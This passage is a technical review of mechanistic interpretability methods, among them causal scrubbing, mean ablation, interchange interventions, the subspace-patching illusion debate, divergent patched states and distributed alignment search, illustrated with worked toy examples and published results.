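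Chan and colleagues object to the older methods for two reasons. First, the average of many activations may be unlike any of them. If a part's activations form a ring, for example, their average is in the empty middle. Second, deleting a part can happen to improve or worsen the output. They imagine a network whose predictions rise when an irrelevant part is set to its average. Mean ablation would make that part look useful on data where the predictions were already too high, and harmful where they were too low.

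Their last objection is that deletion removes variation the network relies on. Suppose a network normally uses parts M1 and M2, but its developers randomly switched parts off during training, so it learned to use M3 whenever M2's output is zero. If M2's average output is zero, mean ablation sets it to zero, the network switches to M3, and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 instead inserts misleading values, and performance drops.

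*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. It also says that researchers often leave some choices implicit, including which dataset supplies the replacements. Mean ablation depends on that choice too, because the mean is computed over a dataset.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still uses mean ablation to check the small circuits it finds in language models trained to have mostly zero weights. The paper took inspiration from causal scrubbing but did not adopt it as the test, because the circuits were not fully faithful by its standards. In early results, even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

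They reply that unusual activations matter only if the circuit depends on the deleted parts, and that these activations should then hurt performance far more often than help it. They say accidental shifts probably make the results noisier and the circuits look worse, but seem unlikely to make the circuits look better. To guard against the loss of variation, they also delete the parts they claim are relevant and confirm that performance collapses.

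The replies to the first two objections are reasonable if we want a test that errs towards rejecting circuits. The check for lost variation is weaker. In the M1, M2 and M3 example, someone could falsely claim that M1 and M3 alone produce the behaviour. Mean-ablating M2 would support this claim, and deleting M1 and M3 would severely damage the network's performance, so the claim would pass both tests. The researchers acknowledge that their check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

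### Brackets and induction

Chan and colleagues tried causal scrubbing on a three-layer transformer trained to judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. They tested the hypothesis that two attention heads (components that move information between positions) check the counts and a third checks the running total.

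The training data mixed random strings with adversarial ones, but the researchers used only random strings for scrubbing. The network is right on 99.99 per cent of these. They say they chose them mostly for convenience, because the network performs poorly on adversarial strings and its performance on the full mixture would be harder to explain. They ran 2,000 scrubbed samples for each hypothesis, drawing on 100,000 strings.

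| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads check the counts, a third the running total | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The first two also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of how the first two heads work | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, with details of how the third head works | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
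| Details of all three heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The improvement from 88 to 93 per cent depended on strings such as ")(()", which have equal counts but start with a closing parenthesis. The cruder hypothesis allows such a string to replace a balanced one at the first two heads, but these heads treat the strings differently, so the swap increases the loss. Adding the check on the first parenthesis ruled out this swap and reduced the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. If the dataset had contained no such strings, the two hypotheses would have permitted the same swaps and received the same score. Chan and colleagues add that the cruder hypothesis's score did not clearly show that anything was missing.

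Scores fell as the hypotheses became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. Testing the most specific one combines pieces of up to 51 inputs in one run. Its lower score, 72 per cent against 93 per cent for a vaguer hypothesis, therefore doesn't show that the vaguer one is the better explanation.

The 72 per cent figure is also hard to interpret on its own. About 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, judging from the losses on balanced and unbalanced strings. Ignoring the string and always giving a 26 per cent chance of balance would produce a loss of about 0.57 (using natural logarithms), which converts to 87 per cent on this scale. The most detailed hypothesis therefore scores worse than a constant guess. Its accuracy is better, though, at 82 per cent against 74, so the scrubbed network's outputs still carry some information about the string but are too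 confident when wrong. Both scores look high because the zero point is a confident network with shuffled answers, which has a very large loss. Chan and colleagues chose that zero point because they wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it does, and they warn that the percentage means little as a fraction.

The other study examined induction in a two-layer, attention-only language model. In induction, a model that has seen token A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Redwood Research first tested a simple account in which a second-layer head attends to positions where the previous token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. This account recovered 35 per cent of the loss.

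They then revised the hypothesis to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more information from the first layer. They also accounted for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86 per cent. Part of the rise was expected, because allowing information through more pathways means scrubbing less of it. But the low initial score showed that the textbook account omitted a lot of what the network uses.

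Chan and colleagues drew their dataset from a large collection of web text. They listed tokens after which exact repetition often helps predict the next token, beyond what the current token alone would predict, and kept only passages ending in one of them. They measured the loss on the actual next token, even where repetition would have predicted a different one, because they also wanted to explain how the network decides when to use induction. They note that the same heads do other things, such as matching similar but not identical tokens, and that the choice of dataset determines which of these behaviours the explanation has to cover. The 86 per cent result therefore applies to passages where induction is likely to help.

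Some months later, a co-author wrote in the comments that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret such scores. They would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95 per cent. With lower scores, they couldn't tell whether an explanation was mostly right with minor omissions or too incomplete to be useful.

In a later retrospective in the same comments, Buck Shlegeris still calls the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. He considers the negative results the main contribution and says they led the team to abandon interpretability research. He suspects that few others adopted the method because it is fairly annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they deserve. Another commenter replies that researchers have used it with decent success on very small models,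 and that explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well.

### False hypotheses that pass

Redwood Research says that causal scrubbing may not reject a false hypothesis, and describes two ways one can survive even on a dataset where its features aren't confused. In one, a network relies on a rule of thumb that works only sometimes, and other circuits suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. If the dataset contains only cases where the rule works, the suppressing circuits only hurt performance. When a hypothesis omits these circuits, causal scrubbing scrubs them, which improves performance and can offset whatever else the hypothesis has missed.

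In the other case, two parts of a network add the same random noise to the output, each with a variance of 1, so together they contribute a variance of 4. If the hypothesis leaves out the connection between them, causal scrubbing draws their values from separate inputs, which lowers the variance to 2 and improves the network's performance.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 post by Scheurer and colleagues, tests the method on small hand-built programs, where the right explanation is known. One program adds four random digits in a fixed order. The researchers scored all 24 possible orders as hypotheses by average squared error, and on this task the score ranked them sensibly. The right order had an error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the two digits that the program adds first correctly made no difference, and the error grew as the hypothesis got more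 of the intermediate sums wrong.

Causal scrubbing can miss a false hypothesis when the program being tested makes mistakes. Suppose the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11 in equal numbers, and the right answer is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. The program returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The hypothesis says that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and randomises the first, so the program returns a random bit and is still wrong half the time.

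Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100 per cent of the loss recovered. Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, because shuffling the labels also produces an error of one half. A user who noticed that the program performed no better than chance wouldn't have tried to explain its success.

Their other case avoids that objection. The input is three random digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the sum of all four numbers. The program computes the sum and adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number. When the algorithm resamples that number, there are three possible results:

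| Last number | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis scores 100 per cent. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation, because lower error on some inputs offsets higher error on others. Cancellation depends partly on the measure of error. With squared error, the average would rise from 4 to 6, but shuffled labels would give about 55.5, so the false hypothesis would still score 96 per cent.

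Looking at each input separately exposes the mistake, since half the runs have changed. Several commenters proposed comparing the scrubbed output with the network's original output on each input, instead of comparing two averages. One of the Redwood researchers objected that this would require explaining every random quirk, including those that don't affect average performance. A commenter answered that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may be decisive on another. That argument seems right for anyone who wants to use an explanation to predict how a network will behave on new data, while the Redwood position is defensible for someone who only wants to account for an average.

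Scheurer and colleagues also show that the method can't distinguish between two ways of computing the same function inside a single node. They built a program that checks a condition on two digits from 1 to 9 in several steps, and a hypothesis that checks it with a different formula in one step. Both had an error of 0. A reader pointed out that the two formulas agree only when both numbers are positive or both are negative, so the difference between them didn't show up on digits from 1 to 9. Another reader added that a hypothesis can avoid this weakness by naming the intermediate steps. For example, a hypothesis that specifies the stages of a particular sorting method would fail if the network sorted in another way.

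In the comments, a Redwood researcher suggested treating causal scrubbing as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. False hypotheses sometimes make true predictions, so passing the test proves little, but a failed prediction counts seriously against the hypothesis. The same researcher proposed a stricter version in which an opponent chooses the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would catch their cancellation cases, but they expected the result to be a less informative measure of how wrong a hypothesis is.

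The earlier examples illustrate both points. If the opponent can choose the most damaging replacement for each input, the error in the two-bit program rises from 0.5 to 1, and the error in the sum from 2 to 3. But for the features $a$ and $b$ that agree on 95 per cent of inputs, accuracy drops from 90.5 per cent to zero, because every group contains at least one input that gives the wrong answer. If the features agree on the whole dataset, accuracy stays at 100 per cent, because the opponent can draw only from that dataset.

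## Do ordinary inputs guarantee ordinary internal states?

Even if a researcher draws every base and source from the data a network normally receives, swapping activations between them can create internal states that the network would never reach by itself. The swap keeps part of the base's state and inserts part of the source's, and these parts may not normally occur together. A realistic patched state is therefore a separate requirement from realistic inputs.

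Suppose a network tracks two yes-or-no features, A and B. Each is true for half of all natural inputs, and they agree on 95 per cent of them. A researcher draws a base and a source independently, then copies A from the source while leaving B as it was on the base. The source's A carries no information about the base's B, so the two disagree with probability

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12 = 50\%$$

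A and B disagree 5 per cent of the time in the data, but they disagree in 50 per cent of the patched states. That 50 per cent would be the same however often A and B agreed in the data. If they always agreed there, half the patched states would hold a combination that no natural input produces.

The problem can occur even when the input variables are independent. In the addition example from the first section, the base was (4, 2, 8) and the swap changed X + Y from 6 to 11. A sum of 11 with Z = 8 is ordinary. But if other directions in the same layer still encode X = 4 and Y = 2, the patched state combines those values with a sum of 11, a combination that none of the 1,000 inputs produces. This matters only if later layers still use X and Y.

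### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers first argued about such states in connection with swaps along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that a swap can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is normally dormant. Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and combines them into an output:

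$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The input affects the output through $h_3$. $h_1$ varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The output depends on $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always 0. The table shows two swaps from a source of 5 into a base of 1.

| Run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Source | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
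| Swap $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Swap along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both swaps give the source's answer. The second does so because its direction mixes $h_1$, which differs between the inputs, with $h_2$, which can affect the output. The difference in $h_1$ therefore changes $h_2$ from 0 to 2. A researcher looking only at the output might conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

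No input produces either patched state, because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are equal on every input. The mismatch in (1, 0, 5) is harmless because the output does not depend on $h_1$, but (3, 2, 1) produces the correct output through a pathway the network never uses without patching.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. They used DAS to find a direction for this order in the layer-8 MLP, a block that processes each token position separately. They then measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

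| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the weights reading it ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the entire MLP state did nothing useful, yet copying one direction within it had a substantial effect. That effect mostly disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. They therefore concluded that the MLP direction activated a dormant pathway, while the direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was genuine. An MLP direction can easily contain such a part, because the output weights cancel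 at least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the removal test in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In the toy network, even $h_3$ has a part that the output weights map to zero. When that part is removed, the swap changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test rejects $h_3$, which everyone agrees is a genuine direction.

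However, their calculation doesn't restore the shortened direction to unit length. Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the line that the remaining direction spans, which requires a unit vector. With a unit vector, the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, because the toy network has a single output and removing the ignored part leaves every direction pointing the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish the two cases in this network.

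Wu and colleagues also count flipping only 4.2 per cent of answers as finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of the prompts right. They note that on Makelov and colleagues' measure, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would be a reduction of about 50 per cent, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that networks often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this much influence would change the answer.

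A second experiment, on factual recall, is more clearly flawed because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues note, the trivial high-level model from the addition task, which always returns the source's answer, would pass this test.

More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and describe these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They write that interchange interventions stay, by construction, within the set of states that inputs can produce. This is true of the copied values, but combining them with the rest of the base state can create a state outside that set. Even the genuine swap in the toy network creates (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce.

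The reply weakens the evidence from GPT-2 and shows that the removal test is unreliable. But it doesn't explain away the toy example, where $h_2$ is 0 on every input and so can't be part of how the network normally computes its answer.

### Measuring how far patched states drift

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025; ICLR 2026), Grant, Han and colleagues ask how common such states are and when they matter. They call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the range of natural states for the class the swap is meant to produce.

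Grant and colleagues begin with a geometric example in which the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The source is at $(r, 0)$ and the base at $(0, r)$, both on the edge. Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre, about 41 per cent farther than the edge. They prove that coordinate swaps always stay within a set of states only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition.

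The theorem concerns which states are possible, not how often they occur. If A and B agree on 95 per cent of inputs and all four combinations of their values occur, an ideal swap of A produces only combinations that ordinary inputs also produce, but it makes disagreement ten times as common, raising it from 5 to 50 per cent.

Grant and colleagues then measured three kinds of intervention on language models with seven or eight billion parameters:

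- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
- **Boundless DAS** is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

They matched each altered state with the natural state it was meant to imitate and compared the two collections using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that points in one collection would have to move to reproduce the other. As a baseline, they compared natural states with each other. All three interventions produced distances above this baseline.

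Boundless DAS is the only one of the three that copies values from a source run into a base run, so the direct evidence about interchange interventions comes from one model and one task. The distance also doesn't show whether later layers react to the difference. Grant and colleagues caution that divergence alone doesn't make a method or its conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

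A change is harmless to a computation if the computation gives the same result with and without it. Grant and colleagues use a small matrix in their conference slides:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix},\quad v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad Wv=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding $v$ to a state $h$ changes the state, but $W(h+v)=Wh$, so any computation that uses only the result is unaffected. In the first row, the addition changes the two weights' contributions by 1 and −1, which cancel. The change therefore matters for a claim about what one weight contributes, but not for a claim about what the whole matrix computes.

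Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states but affects behaviour after the intervention. It can also be pernicious when normally active parts cancel and a swap disturbs only one of them. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

and the answer depends on the sign of $y$. On natural inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so $h_3$ and $h_4$ determine the answer. Take a base state of (1, 1, 1, 1), where $y = 1$, and a source state of (3, 3, −1, −1), where $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$, the source's answer. The swap passes in the other direction too. A researcher could get a perfect score for the claim that $h_2$ holds the answer, although $h_2$ has no net effect in any ordinary run. Grant and colleagues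 think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

The main example, which uses mean-difference patching, is less convincing. A small circuit recognises two states as class A and two as class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B states makes the circuit classify both as A. One is reclassified through a unit that no natural state activates, and the other through a unit that natural A states also use, so only one of the two cases involves a hidden pathway.

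They report that moving the patched state back among the natural A states removes the effect, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused it. But the move ends at the average of the two A states, which the circuit doesn't classify as A either, so the effect would disappear whatever had caused it.

The choice of base still matters after a swap has passed, as an extension of this circuit shows. The extended circuit receives a context signal that can push it towards a third answer, C. Ordinary A and B states need a signal above 1.25 for this, but one patched state needs only 0.75. Tests with signals below 0.75 would miss this effect of the swap, while a signal of 1 would reveal it. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Since nobody can test every context, they recommend reporting the divergence and checking whether a swap's effect depends on context.

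Their slides offer a simple way to think about the earlier dispute. A swap through a hidden pathway may support the claim to have found *a* pathway that does something, but not *the* pathway that does it.

### The Counterfactual Latent loss

Grant and colleagues also try to keep patched states close to natural ones while DAS searches for a subspace. For each swap, the high-level model specifies which values the patched state should represent. The researchers find natural inputs with those values and average their internal states. This average, $h_{\text{CL}}$, becomes a target for the patched state $\hat h$, through an extra penalty called the Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss:

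$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as it. Training minimises $\epsilon\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}$ is the usual loss on counterfactual labels and $\epsilon$ weights the penalty.

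On a price-tagging task with a seven-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. On artificial data with ten classes and two relevant features, a version that applied the penalty only to the aligned subspaces, and left out the usual loss, had a clearer effect:

| Training | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
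| Modified CL loss alone | 0.007 | 99.88% |

The distance fell by 78 per cent without a drop in accuracy. Alignments with less divergence also tended to transfer better to classes outside their training set. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on those classes. The runs used three different losses, though, so this doesn't establish that lower divergence caused the better transfer.

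The main difficulty is finding suitable inputs, because every swap needs at least one natural state with exactly the right combination of values. The price data contained few such states because prices vary continuously, so Grant and colleagues generated a new text for each swap. If A and B always agree, no natural text could supply a target with A true and B false.

The high-level model also determines which states are averaged to make each target, so the targets depend on that model even when it is false. A target that averages several different states may be unlike any of them, which was one of the objections to mean ablation in the previous section. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and that a small distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

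### Can distance reveal the wrong mechanism?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' normal answers stayed the same. After each intervention, they switched the pathways off. If this changed a successful answer, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

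Each pair of prompts differed in one variable, such as whether the subject was "king" or "queen". Liu and Chen tested whether, among successful interventions, wrong-mechanism cases lay further from natural states than genuine ones. Their score is 0.5 for a measure that does no better than chance and 1 for a measure that ranks every wrong-mechanism case above every genuine one. On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism cases were, if anything, closer to natural states.

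Liu and Chen had more success when they looked at later layers. In their test, they rerun the patched model while holding each later neuron within the range it takes on natural inputs that give the same output, and measure how much of the decision disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. These high scores are partly due to the test's design, because for one type of pathway the test almost repeats the operation that defines the right label. Liu and Chen treat that type as a sanity check.

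In the harder case, as with A and B at the start of this section, each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. The test's score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations closer to natural combinations beforehand raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in some settings, but no version worked reliably.

Experiments with planted pathways can't establish how often hidden pathways occur naturally in networks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. The figure was about 30 per cent for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had barred that search from using the genuine direction. The test often misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, so these results provide little evidence about them.

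*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patched state if its Mahalanobis distance from natural states exceeds 2. This distance accounts for how much the natural states vary in each direction. The library labels a flagged state pernicious if the swap's effect is at least 10 per cent of the original difference in output, and harmless otherwise.

This rule would reject the genuine swap in the toy network, because (1, 0, 5) is outside the natural range and has a large effect. The threshold also looks too low for activations with many dimensions. If natural states follow a bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions, a typical one already has a Mahalanobis distance of about 10. Liu and Chen also found that Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, scoring 0.32 in one setting and 0.82 in another.

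Patching a control position as well gives better evidence that an effect isn't just general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares patches at two neighbouring token positions in Gemma 3. Both patches caused almost the same drift from normal activations, but one recovered 24.3 per cent of the model's original confidence and the other recovered none. General disruption would probably have affected both positions, so the recovery seems specific to the position where it occurred, although a hidden pathway there is still possible.

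### False passes and false failures

A test may never separate correlated variables if its base and source inputs stay close to the data. But separating them may create a patched state that sets off some reaction in the network and makes a correct explanation fail, as a member of the causal scrubbing team warned.

Two imaginary networks illustrate both risks. Each stores A at one site and B at another, and outputs A. The second network also checks whether A and B agree, and gives no answer when they don't. In each network, a researcher tests an explanation by swapping the value at the A site. The explanation tested on the first network is false: it says the A site holds B. The one tested on the second is correct. It says the network outputs whatever its A site holds, which is true for 95 per cent of natural inputs.

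| Source inputs | A and B disagree after the swap | False explanation passes | Correct explanation passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, with the same B as the base | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Any natural input | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Written so that A and B are independent | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Matching pairs on B keeps the test from rejecting the correct explanation, but also from rejecting the false one. Using independent features makes the false explanation detectable, but the results also count against the correct one. Random natural pairs have both problems, because the features are still strongly correlated in the source but not in the patched state.

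The 50 per cent in the last column is a false failure if the explanation is meant to describe the network on ordinary data, where the check rarely operates. But if the explanation is meant to describe the complete mechanism, the swaps have revealed a real part of the network that it omits.

A researcher can use only natural pairs that share B and differ in A, so that the patched combination of A and B is always the source's own. But such pairs make up just $2\times0.95\times0.05 = 9.5$ per cent of the pairs that share B, and each contains one of the rare inputs on which A and B disagree. If the features always agree, there are no such pairs. Matching the inputs also doesn't match every part of the internal state. Makelov and colleagues used prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and still argued that the swap activated a dormant pathway. Copying the whole activation vector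 at one position avoids mixing states there, but doesn't show which part of the vector matters.

Researchers can supply the missing cases by writing synthetic inputs on which A and B disagree. The network then produces the unusual combination itself in a complete run, so the parts of that combination at least fit together. However, researchers can no longer be sure that the network treats these inputs as it treats normal ones. In the second network, the synthetic inputs would trigger the consistency check before any swap, which would reveal why the explanation failed.

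Causal tracing, a method for locating where a network uses information, corrupts the input with random noise and then restores selected activations. This avoids having to find a suitable source input, but the resulting internal states are not realistic. Redwood Research adds that the noise may have no effect if the activations are much larger. Noise also provides no value of A or B for the high-level model, so causal tracing can show that a site matters, but it doesn't supply a counterfactual label for testing what the site represents.

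Resampling from real inputs avoids random noise, but it can still separate values that usually occur together. In the appendix on causal scrubbing, Redwood Research say they draw related unimportant values from the same input partly to keep the network's inputs "somewhat reasonable". They want to preserve some of the correlations in the training data, but say they aren't sure which ones matter.

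## What happens when the alignment is learned from the chosen pairs?

In most of the examples so far, researchers chose where in the network to look for a high-level variable and used the pairs only to test that choice. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also uses the pairs to find the location. Training adjusts a subspace until swaps on the chosen pairs give the counterfactual labels, and the researcher then scores the subspace on the same pairs or similar ones. A poor set of pairs can therefore lead DAS to the wrong subspace and also give that subspace a high score.

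### How the pairs select a subspace

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduce DAS with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each hidden value mixes both inputs.

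Suppose a researcher thinks that $h_1$ holds the first input. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the counterfactual label is "true", because the source's first input and the base's second input are both 1. But the swap combines the source's $h_1$ of 0.60 with the base's $h_2$ of 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false". If we rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates equal the two inputs, and swapping the first coordinate gives the right answer on every pair.

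DAS finds such a rotation $\mathbf{R}$ by using gradient descent to reduce the average loss

$$\ell(\mathbf{R}) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p_{\mathbf{R}}\big(\mathcal{H}_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where $p_{\mathbf{R}}$ is the probability that the patched network gives to the counterfactual label.

In the small network, the unrotated $h_1$ fails on only one of the 16 ordered pairs, the base (0, 1) with the source (1, 1). If the researcher left that pair out, $h_1$ and the correct direction would both have an IIA of 100 per cent, and DAS could learn either. If it learned $h_1$ and someone later tried the missing pair, the failure would look like evidence against the high-level model, even though the error is in the alignment and the high-level model is correct. Retraining with all 16 pairs would fix the alignment.

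Geiger and colleagues' main task is hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the correct output is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. They tested a high-level model that computes the two equalities separately against a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons. DAS found an alignment in the first layer with an IIA of 100 per cent, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent. Both scores are on the training pairs, and the DAS score is the best of three runs.

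Scores on training pairs are harder to trust when the subspace is large. Specifying a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional layer takes $k(d-k)$ numbers. That is 64 for 8 dimensions out of 16, but 131,072 for 256 out of 768, the largest subspace that Geiger and colleagues used in BERT.

A large subspace can also hold the information needed to compute a variable rather than the variable itself. In BERT's task, which used word pairs such as "pug" and "dog", DAS found a subspace with a perfect score for which word is more general. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 97 or 98 per cent. They concluded that the subspace stores the two words, not the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored about 50 per cent, which is chance, so that network's subspace does seem to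 hold the equality relation itself.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. Training the rotation didn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, which is fair for the small networks. The wide ones, however, apparently had enough random directions for training to find some that gave the right labels.

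### Any network can be mapped to any algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require an alignment to be a rotation, which is a restricted kind of alignment. Sutter and colleagues instead use an alignment map $\phi$, which can be any reversible function of a layer's state. To make a swap, we apply $\phi$ to the base and source states, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$.

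They prove that some map of this kind perfectly aligns any algorithm with any network, under every input-restricted intervention, if five assumptions hold:

1. **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be numbered, as finite strings of text can.
2. **Input-injectivity.** Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. **Output-surjectivity.** In every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that makes the network give it, without a tie.
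4. **Enough room.** The network is deep and wide enough to give each high-level variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. **A correct network.** The network solves the task.

The algorithm must solve the same task, so "any algorithm" means any way of computing the right answers.

The proof works one layer at a time, and the addition network illustrates it. The base is again (4, 2, 8), the source is (2, 9, 7), and the hypothesis is that some coordinate holds X + Y.

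1. There are only countably many inputs and swaps, so the network reaches only countably many states. Real numbers are uncountable, so $\phi$ can give every reached state a different value on every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, and we can read X + Y from it.
2. Copying one coordinate from source to base produces a mixture. The copied coordinate identifies (2, 9, 7), and the others identify (4, 2, 8). Together they determine the counterfactual label, 19.
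3. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can choose what $\phi^{-1}$ does with it. We choose a state from which the network answers 19. Output-surjectivity guarantees that there is one, and because networks are continuous, its neighbours work too. That leaves uncountably many candidates, enough to give every mixture its own state.

If the hypothesis had been Y + Z, we would have picked a state that leads to 20, and it would have passed too. The map works as a lookup table that already contains the desired result of every swap. Measuring how far the patched states are from ordinary ones wouldn't reliably detect this, because we can choose a state as close as we like to the state for an ordinary problem whose answer is 19.

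Adding discriminating pairs, the earlier remedy for wrong explanations, fails here because whoever constructs $\phi$ already knows every pair. But the theorem establishes only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting and note that nothing guarantees that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights satisfies the second assumption with probability one, although rounding in a real computer could violate it. The third can fail in theory, because some language models have tokens they can never rank first, but this seems rare in practice.

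### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested what training can find by comparing rotations with non-linear maps, which they built from reversible neural networks of varying depth. On hierarchical equality, rotations reproduced the known pattern, in which the IIA for the two equalities falls sharply by the third layer. With a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it was no longer evidence of where the network holds the equalities.

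In networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent for the two equalities in the best of five runs, where guessing gives 50. The map was trained on 1.28 million pairs and tested on 10,000 fresh ones. The inputs were random vectors from a continuous range, so practically every test vector was new and the map couldn't have relied on memorising particular pairs. It probably learned to compute equality itself, using the information about the input that survives in random activations.

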